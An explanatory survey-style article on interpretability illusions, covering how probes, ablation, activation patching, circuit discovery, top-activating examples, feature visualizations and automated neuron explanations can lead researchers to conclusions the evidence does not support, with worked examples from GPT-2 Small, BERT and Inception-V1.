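# Interpretability illusions: how evidence from inside neural networks misleads researchers

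## What do researchers measure inside a network, and what is an interpretability illusion?

An interpretability illusion is a result from inside a neural network that seems to show what the network represents or computes, but does not. Interpretability research studies what trained networks learn and why they behave as they do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Training produces a large collection of numbers, called weights, but no explanation of what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for that explanation by measuring the network's internal states, changing them, and drawing conclusions from the results about how the network works. Illusions arise in this last step, where often the measurement is correct but the conclusion does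 not follow from it.

### The parts of a transformer

Researchers mostly study transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers use to pass information and that does no processing itself.

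A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information from one position to another. Each head computes how much weight the current token should give to each earlier token, which researchers describe as the head "attending" to those tokens. It then reads something from the residual stream at those positions and writes it into the residual stream at the current position. The MLP works on each position separately. GPT-2 Small is a twelve-layer model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use because it is small. In each layer, its MLP expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a matrix, the down-projection, to get back to 768 numbers. The 3,072 values in the middle are the layer's neurons. An activation is the vector that the network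 computes at one of these places, for one token position and one input.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the down-projection, a matrix from 3,072 dimensions to 768, must send at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. Those dimensions make up at least three quarters of the space in which the neuron values vary. Changes along them never reach the rest of the network. A researcher can still measure these changes, and may find a regular pattern that has no effect on the output.

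### Neurons and directions

Networks would be easiest to interpret if each neuron represented one concept. Some vision models come close in their early layers, where many neurons clearly detect curves. Neurons that represent a single concept seem to be rare in language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

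Researchers therefore often look at directions instead of single neurons. An activation is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts (or "features") correspond to directions. If features are present to the degrees x₁, x₂, … and have the directions W₁, W₂, …, then the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". There is little reason to look at single coordinates in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model's behavior would be unchanged.

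Elhage and colleagues favour superposition as the explanation for why a network mixes concepts within a neuron. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features stored in nearly perpendicular directions interfere, so one active feature makes others look slightly active too. A network can tolerate this interference when each feature is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from about 90% of inputs, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, at least four of the five directions have some component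 along any given axis, so a neuron on that axis would look polysemantic. They say it is very unclear how far this carries over to large networks. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because features at an angle to the neuron axes would produce them even without it.

The evidence for the linear hypothesis is mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version looks false, since language models represent some features in other ways, such as the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and results depend heavily on how the researcher defines the feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, simple linear classifiers told white pieces from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but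 told "mine" from "yours" with 99% accuracy. Much of the literature still takes linearity as a working assumption. This matters because a linear tool returns a direction for any concept the researcher asks about, whether or not the network has one.

### Five kinds of evidence

The oldest method is to read top-activating examples. A researcher runs a dataset through the network, sorts the inputs by how strongly they activate a neuron or direction, and reads the top ten or so. If those inputs share a theme, the researcher labels the neuron or direction with it.

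A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the activations contain this information in a form the probe can extract.

Ablation and activation patching are interventions, in which researchers change a component's activation and observe the effect on the output. Ablation replaces the activation with zero, an average or some other uninformative value. Activation patching replaces it with the component's activation from a run on another input. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a model processes "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation taken from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model then outputs "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

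Dictionary features come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry has a direction in activation space, and researchers mostly label it by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly. The best-known case is a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model wrote more about the bridge.

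To build a replacement model, researchers replace part of the network with a simpler or more readable substitute, then trace the computation through it. The trace describes the original network only to the extent that the substitute computes in the same way.

### Indirect object identification

Researchers often test these methods on one small task. The model must complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed some milk to" by giving the name that appears only once, in this case "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 Small does this.

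Wang and colleagues mainly measured the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score a language model gives each token in its vocabulary before it produces probabilities. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so the ratio between the two names' probabilities is e raised to the logit difference. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and the right name was ahead 99.3% of the time. These figures compare only the two names, but the model also gives probability to other tokens, and the right name received 49% on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it scored answers more strictly.

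They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which do their work in steps:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before and register where.
2. Four S-Inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero), bring that information to the last token. The S stands for the subject, here John.
3. Three Name Mover heads, in layers 9 and 10, attend to the names and copy whichever they attend to. The signal from the S-Inhibition heads turns their attention away from John, so they copy "Mary".

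The position part of that signal matters more than the identity of the name. It has two values, "avoid the name in first place" and "avoid the name in second place", so it could plausibly lie along a single direction. This makes the task convenient for testing methods of finding directions.

To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every attention head outside it with its average activation. The remaining heads kept 87% of the logit difference. They call this score faithfulness, but it compares only outputs, so it doesn't show whether the steps in between are right. A smaller circuit, without some of the heads, came even closer to the full model on the same score. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing some of these sets left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the original logit difference.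 Despite these gaps, their account remains one of the most detailed of any behaviour in a language model.

### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a researcher studies the position signal in these sentences. There are four quite different things to say about it, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. The information is decodable. A classifier can tell from the activations whether the repeated name came first or second.
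2. Changing it changes the output. If the researcher overwrites part of an activation with its value from a sentence in which the names are swapped, the model shifts toward "John".
3. The model uses it on ordinary inputs. With nobody intervening, the Name Mover heads read this signal and direct their attention by it.
4. The model runs this algorithm. It finds the names, detects the repeated one and outputs the other, by the steps that the researcher describes.

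Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly distinguish information that is present from information that enters the computation, and the finding that a component matters from an account of what it does. To learn whether a network uses some information, they recommend removing or changing it and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. This test does not fully separate influence from use, because an intervention can push a network into a state that it never enters by itself. The output may then change for reasons that play no part in normal operation.

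Supporting the algorithm requires yet another kind of evidence, ideally a prediction that would fail if the algorithm were wrong. Wang and colleagues predicted that if the model relies on detecting repeated names, mentioning Mary again should confuse it. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time when they added a sentence about Mary, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences and 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. This is decent support for the algorithm, although they concede that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

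An interpretability illusion is evidence that supports only a weak claim, or none, but that someone takes as support for a stronger one. For example, a probe's 99% accuracy becomes an illusion when a researcher concludes from it that the model relies on the information the probe detects.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, used the term "interpretability illusion" for neurons in Google's language model BERT that seemed to encode one simple concept until the researchers changed the dataset. Makelov and colleagues later extended the term to patching. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had already found the problem in saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels supposedly behind a classifier's decision. Some of these maps hardly change when researchers randomize the network's weights.

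Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this job took it over. A researcher who had run only that ablation would have concluded that the Name Mover heads hardly matter. The four claims are therefore not strictly ordered, since a model can use a component on every ordinary input and still lose almost nothing when a researcher removes it.

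## In what different ways can internal evidence be wrong?

A probe can find information that the model ignores, and an ablation can hide an important component. These errors have different causes and need different remedies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, sorts such errors into four failure modes. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict what the photographs showed, because it tested so many spots that some matched by chance and did not correct for this.

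### Four failure modes

*The Dead Salmons* treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about the network, such as "What does it output for this sentence?" or "What would it output without this attention head?" To score an explanation e, a researcher chooses a set of questions and averages the error over them:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

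Here D measures how far apart two answers are. The researcher also chooses which explanations to allow, such as all linear probes or all sets of attention heads. The best explanation is the allowed one with the lowest L.

Estimation error arises because researchers only see a finite sample. The explanation that fits the sample best may not be the best one overall, and another dataset or random seed might favor a different one. Suppose a researcher tests each of a layer's 3,072 neurons for a correlation with whether a sentence is about sport, using the usual 5% significance threshold. Even if no neuron has anything to do with sport, about 150 will pass the test.

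Evidence can mislead through misspecification, which means that even the best explanation the researcher's method allows is poor. Suppose a model stores the days of the week on a circle, and a researcher looks for a direction along which they lie in order. No direction will fit well, because the week repeats and a line has to put two consecutive days at opposite ends.

Internal evidence can fit several incompatible explanations equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. Suppose all the French sentences in a dataset come from court rulings, and none of the other sentences do. If a neuron responds to exactly the French sentences, it could be detecting French or legal language, and researchers can't tell which from that dataset alone.

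Finally, a researcher's claim may not match what they measured. Suppose a probe predicts a writer's gender from a model's activations with 95% accuracy, and the researcher reports that the model uses gender when it grades essays. The probe could be just as accurate even if gender had no effect on the grades.

A single result can suffer from several of these problems at once. The paper's demonstration, which finds traces of sentiment in a BERT model with random weights, combines estimation error with a mismatch. Larger samples and statistical corrections reduce estimation error, a high L reveals misspecification, and comparison with a randomized network exposes many mismatches. Non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems, is harder to deal with because the competing explanations would fit more data of the same kind equally well.

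### Underspecification and overdetermination

Non-identifiability has two sources. One is underspecification, where many predictive explanations fit the same data. It mainly affects probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. For example, a linear probe on GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 weights. With only 500 labelled examples, infinitely many settings of those weights will generally give identical outputs on all 500 and different outputs on other inputs.

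The remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example only probes with small weights or only those that use a few neurons. But the restriction is an assumption about the network, not a finding. *The Dead Salmons* admits that researchers could choose restrictions to get the explanation they prefer, and asks only that they report the choice.

The other source is overdetermination, where several causal routes in the network are each enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects ablation, patching and the search for circuits. The paper illustrates it with a tiny system whose input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X.

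A researcher tests possible circuits by setting every component outside the circuit to 0 and checking whether the output still equals X. It does if they keep only A, only B, or both, so three circuits get a perfect score. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it rules out the complete circuit and leaves a tie between A and B. No general preference for simplicity can break this tie, since swapping A and B leaves the system unchanged.

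A different intervention shows which circuit is right. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the system outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it treats A as irrelevant. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. Setting A to 1 here is a case of activation patching, because A would be 1 on a run with X = 1.

So underspecification and overdetermination need different remedies. In the probe example, the surplus explanations come from a flexible method and a small dataset, so it helps to exclude some. In the system with A and B, both routes really exist, and excluding explanations can throw out the true one. It helps more to add interventions, including some on which the candidate explanations disagree. If one of the allowed explanations correctly predicts the result of every intervention, adding interventions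 can rule out other explanations but not that one. It is hard to know which interventions to add, because in a large network a second route may be active only in some contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would reveal it.

Overdetermination also limits what researchers can conclude from a correct patching result. The experiment measures a well-defined quantity, which is how much the output changes when they patch one component. But if the network has other routes to the same output, the experiment can't establish whether that component is the only place where the network does the task.

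### How many explanations can fit one network?

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested the two main strategies of mechanistic interpretability on multilayer perceptrons small enough to search exhaustively (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*). In one strategy, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then work out what its parts compute. In the other, they start from a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that correspond to its variables. They judge the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patching experiments in which the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

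According to the summary in *The Dead Salmons*, both strategies produced multiple incompatible explanations, even for random networks. Many circuits were faithful and minimal but incompatible with one another. Two incompatible algorithms could also both have high interchange accuracy.

Two different algorithms can explain the same outputs. For example, "exclusive or" outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always give the same output but use different intermediate steps, so no test of inputs and outputs alone can tell them apart.

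These tiny networks show that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but not how often this matters in a language model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, offers some evidence from GPT-2 Small and the task with Mary and John. He ran automatic circuit discovery with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published implementations, and 7,561 returned a circuit that met his threshold. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined connections. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour comes from. The two most common statements were a widely distributed mechanism in the early layers (41%) and a sparse mechanism in the late layers (28%).

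Much of the disagreement comes from comparing small circuits with large ones, so it doesn't show that the circuits are arbitrary. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in which layers dominate, against 38% for random circuits. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described also spans earlier and later layers, so "early" and "late" may each be partly right.

Some of this disagreement is not non-identifiability in the strict sense, because analysts who ablate or score differently are asking somewhat different questions. Holding only the scoring method fixed reduced the share of statement pairs that disagreed from 73% to 59%. Changing the sample of prompts made almost no difference, so that kind of estimation error is not the cause. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint on one model and one task, but it suggests that two competent analysts could report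 quite different circuits for the same behaviour.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Many researchers reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it helps people predict and control the model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) take roughly this view of interchange accuracy in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the higher it is, the more confidently researchers can reason about the algorithm as a stand-in for the network. At 100%, the algorithm faithfully describes how the network behaves under the interventions researchers performed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also see little problem with describing the same computation in more than one way. For example, the formula x − x + x gives back x, and we can view it as copying the input in either of two ways.

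This reply is right for some purposes, such as predicting the system with A and B on ordinary inputs, where either small circuit is always correct. But anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that the model runs this particular algorithm, because an incompatible algorithm might have scored just as well. *The Dead Salmons* leans towards the pragmatic view, but points out that researchers who want to find the true algorithm still need evidence that singles it out.

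Accepting this reply also means accepting a limit on control. When X is 1, removing A would not force the output to 0, because B would keep it at 1. A researcher who knows only about A would not expect this. The stand-in is reliable for the kinds of intervention the researcher has tried, but rival explanations that give the same predictions for those can give different predictions for all other kinds.

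*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. If researchers change an activation and the model refuses more often, they have learned that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't conclude from this that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal), as a safety measure must.

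In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) discuss theories of how training shapes models. They argue that prediction and control are necessary signs of understanding but not sufficient ones. Someone can predict a property of the next model by fitting a curve to earlier ones, without knowing what drives it.

### Missing a real mechanism

The same failures can also produce false negatives, where a researcher misses a mechanism that exists. In the system with A and B, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though together they produce all of the behavior. Both components are always active in that system, whereas in GPT-2 Small other heads partly take over when the Name Movers are removed.

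Misspecification can also hide a mechanism, as it did when researchers probed the Othello network for black and white instead of "mine" and "yours". Wu and colleagues raise a similar problem with patching whole neurons. Researchers who do this assume that each neuron has its own role, so they miss variables that the network spreads across many neurons. In one example, a simple network solved an equality task by exactly the steps a person might expect, but those steps appeared only in patterns across many neurons.

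Perhaps more often, researchers find only part of the answer. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may identify one real causal pathway but miss others that contribute. Researchers then cannot easily tell whether the known pathway is sufficient or just one of several.

Even a test for illusions can reject a genuine result. Wu and colleagues applied Makelov and colleagues' test to the neuron that carries the signal in the latter's own three-neuron example. The test compares the effect of patching a whole direction with the effect of patching only the part that later computation reads. Patching that part alone produced only 20% of the full effect, so the test would count the correct answer as an illusion. A failed search or check is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism is absent, unless the researcher has shown that the same method works on a known mechanism.

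### What each kind of evidence supports

For several methods, Joshi and colleagues compare what researchers want to conclude with what the evidence supports. The table makes a similar comparison for the main kinds of internal evidence and adds the error that typically explains each difference.

| Evidence | What it can support | Typical error | Claim it overreaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | The strongest responses in this dataset share a theme | Underspecification: other themes fit the same examples | The neuron or direction represents that concept |
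| Probe | A classifier can extract the information | Mismatch: the probe measures presence, not use | The model relies on the information |
| Ablation | Removing the component does or does not change the output on the tested prompts | Overdetermination: other routes also suffice | The component is the mechanism, or plays no part |
| Activation patching | Copying in another value changes the output on the tested prompts | Mismatch: the experiment measures influence, not normal use | The model uses this component in this way on ordinary inputs |
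| Circuit | These components are enough to reproduce the output | Overdetermination: other circuits pass the same test | The model runs this algorithm |
| Dictionary feature | A few dictionary entries at a time rebuild the activations well | Underspecification: other dictionaries may do so too | The entries are the network's own concepts |
| Replacement model | The substitute gives similar outputs | Misspecification if it fits poorly, non-identifiability if it fits well | The trace shows how the original model computes |

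## Does a neuron's meaning hold beyond the examples that suggested it?

When researchers label a neuron from its top-activating examples, they assume that other examples would have suggested the same label. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this on BERT with 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that the final layer computes at the marker token BERT adds to the start of each input. They called each number a neuron, although it is a coordinate of the layer's output, not a value inside an MLP. For each corpus, they read the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron.

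Neuron 221 seemed to encode song titles on the Quora questions, where its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs such as "Mad World" and "Angel". On the Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a bomber attack in 1940 or talks about a new football stadium. On the novels, its top sentences described a character taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron a label that did not fit the other two.

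To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences had something in common. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which corpus it came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| What the annotators saw | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
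|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Top-activating sentences shared a pattern far more often than random sentences did, so the annotators were not just imagining the patterns. But the top sentences for random directions shared patterns as often as those for neurons, and there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept. If the ten top sentences share a theme for almost any direction, the theme is very weak evidence that the network uses that direction to represent it.

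This result is weaker evidence about neurons inside an MLP, which are more likely to be meaningful units than single coordinates of a layer's output. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) likewise found in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that single coordinates of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions in the small language models they studied.

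Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. A neuron with one stable meaning would ideally have one pattern. The average may overstate how much meanings change between corpora, because a single set of sentences can contain several patterns. The sample is also small, with five to eight sets of top sentences for neurons from each corpus. But random directions and neurons gave such similar results that a larger sample would probably not show the labels to be reliable.

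### Why do so many directions look meaningful?

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the corpora. A simple linear classifier could identify the source corpus of most sentences from their activations, so each corpus occupies its own region of activation space. There is no particular reason to expect the sentences furthest along a direction in one region to resemble those furthest along it in another. How strongly a sentence must activate a neuron to rank among the top also depends on the corpus. When the researchers compared the top ten activations for pairs of corpora, the ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other.

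This explains why the patterns differ. To explain why patterns appear at all, Bolukbasi and colleagues point to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences about one topic form a cluster. The ten sentences farthest along a direction often come from the same cluster and therefore share a topic, even if the direction means nothing.

To test this, they compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbors. They scored the overlap between the two sets of similarities from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions that the annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for the others. The difference suggests that clusters contribute to the patterns, but both scores are low, so the result gives weaker support to the paper's conclusion that the patterns arise mainly from clusters.

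A few unusual sentences also appeared in many of the lists. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from all the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. These outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and even 10%.

The annotators are another source of error. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, though the annotators did not all judge the same directions.

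### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Some directions do have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a network could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction along which mathematical sentences become more common from any starting point.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only in the region that one kind of text occupies.
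- A local concept is a cluster of mathematical sentences, with no direction along which they become steadily more common.

They looked for global directions by counting words. For each neuron, they divided a corpus into fifths by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Five numbers in random order would steadily rise or fall only 1.7% of the time. Within a single corpus, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora, but this would almost never happen by chance if the four orders were random and independent. The trends most often involved quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "are". This is evidence for some global directions, although they seem to concern basic features of language more than topics like song titles.

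A careful description of a neuron is limited to the data it was tested on. On Quora questions, neuron 221 activates most strongly for questions about songs, but results from the other corpora refute the broader claim that it encodes song titles in all text. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every such interpretation on several datasets.

Choosing neurons whose function is partly known may also help. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied neurons whose output weights promote one particular token, such as "go". They took their examples from the Pile, a large collection of datasets that includes code, books and academic writing. In 46 of 50 cases, the top examples came from three or more of these datasets. They argue that this variety makes the illusion less likely. That is plausible, but most neurons do not have such an obvious role.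 They also concede that they looked only at each neuron's maximal activations.

### What do the highest activations leave out?

Even within one dataset, a neuron's highest activations can be a small and unrepresentative part of what it responds to. For example, a researcher might label a hypothetical neuron "legal terms" because its top 20 tokens are all legal terms, such as "plaintiff". But if the neuron is active (above 0) on 20,000 tokens of all kinds, and the dataset contains only 2,000 legal terms, then at most 10% of the tokens that activate it are legal terms.

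We can test the label by treating it as a prediction that the neuron is active on legal terms and nothing else. Precision is the share of legal terms on which the neuron is active. Recall is the share of the neuron's active tokens that are legal terms. The table gives both for each band of activation. A legal term counts towards a band's precision only if the neuron's activation on it falls in that band.

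| Activation | Active tokens | Legal terms among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 4.5% |
| 4 to 8 | 1,000 | 310 | 31% | 15.5% |
| Above 0, up to 4 | 18,900 | 1,000 | 5% | 50% |
| All active tokens | 20,000 | 1,400 | 7% | 70% |

The label fits the strongest activations well, where 90% of tokens are legal terms. Over the whole range, however, 93% of the tokens that activate the neuron are not legal terms. Suppose the average activation in the three bands is 9, 5 and 1, for legal terms and other tokens alike. Then legal terms account for about 14% of the neuron's total activation, and the top 20 tokens for less than 1%. A researcher who read another hundred examples from the top of the list would still see mostly legal terms, but one who read examples from the lower bands would quickly find that the label misses most of the tokens.

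In this example, the weakest band contributes 76% of the total activation, but the top 20 tokens don't show whether it affects the network's output. Weak activations may be mostly interference from other features, with no effect on later layers. If so, the label "legal terms" could describe everything that matters about the neuron. To find out, the researcher would have to change the weak activations and measure the effect on the output.

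Cunningham and colleagues found a dictionary feature that activates mainly on apostrophes and more weakly on similar tokens, such as other punctuation. But the single coordinate of the residual stream that best represents apostrophes carries different information at different levels of activation. A list of the ten strongest activations for each could make the two look much more alike than they are. Even the dictionary feature does not activate on every apostrophe, because other features cover phrases such as "I'll" and "don't".

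### Images that maximize a unit's activation

Researchers who study vision models can also generate an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to raise the activation. The result, called a feature visualization, does not depend on which images are in a dataset, but it still shows only what activates the unit most strongly.

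Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make these visualizations show almost anything. They gave the image classifier Inception-V1 a small circuit that detects whether the input is a natural image or a visualization in progress. On natural images, a unit for feathers responds to feathers as before. During visualization, the circuit switches to another signal, so the resulting image shows a donut or the Mona Lisa. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same image without changing the accuracy.

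Most networks have not been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception-V1. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by visualizations and natural images of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Much of the network therefore processes visualizations differently from the natural images they are supposed to explain.

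Suppose a researcher knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the exact images that produce them. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting the unit's response to other images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing halfway between the two values. Visualizations may still be informative for a particular network. The researchers recommend using them to find hypotheses, not to confirm them.

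### Testing written explanations

A better test of a label is whether it predicts activations on new text. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this test for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
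2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts.
3. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because they only describe a correlation.

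Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe a stricter score that Bills and colleagues proposed but rarely used because it was expensive. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

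An explanation scores 1 if its predictions leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation instead, after finding it a reasonable proxy.

They also searched for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. In layer 10, neurons scored 0.147 on average, and the directions they found scored 0.718. But the search adjusted each direction to match the activations predicted from an explanation, so a successful search would produce a high score whether or not the network uses the direction.

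*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8. The researchers had another language model write sentences containing words that fit an explanation, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered it. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in one test sentence but was active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

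These explanations scored so well in the original test because each score came from only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The explanation will almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names. A better explainer than GPT-4 might make this mistake less often, but the test would still miss it.

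Their own test is strict in a different way, because it counts any activation above zero as active. A faint response to an unrelated word therefore lowers recall as much as a strong one, and a higher threshold might well have improved recall. They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the original score and their own. But they sampled only from explanations that had originally scored at least 0.8, so the original score may still help separate good explanations from bad ones across all neurons.

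Huang and colleagues then tested whether the explanations identify neurons that affect the model's behaviour. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the values of some neurons with their values from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should output 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation score had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the explanations had failed to identify useful neurons that did exist.

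They found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough. This is a weaker objection to the explanations, because a neuron can respond to years even if other neurons do too.

Some explanations are too vague to test properly. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". One explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark.

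### Do dictionary features keep their meaning?

Cunningham and colleagues applied the same automated scoring to dictionary features from Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They compared the features with single coordinates, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods. Dictionary features scored higher on average, including against random directions, a comparison that BERT's neurons had failed. The advantage was large in the early layers but almost disappeared in the last one.

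Individual scores varied a lot. Among the first five features in one dictionary, they ranged from −0.11, for a feature described as "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a feature that responds to the number 5 and more weakly to names.

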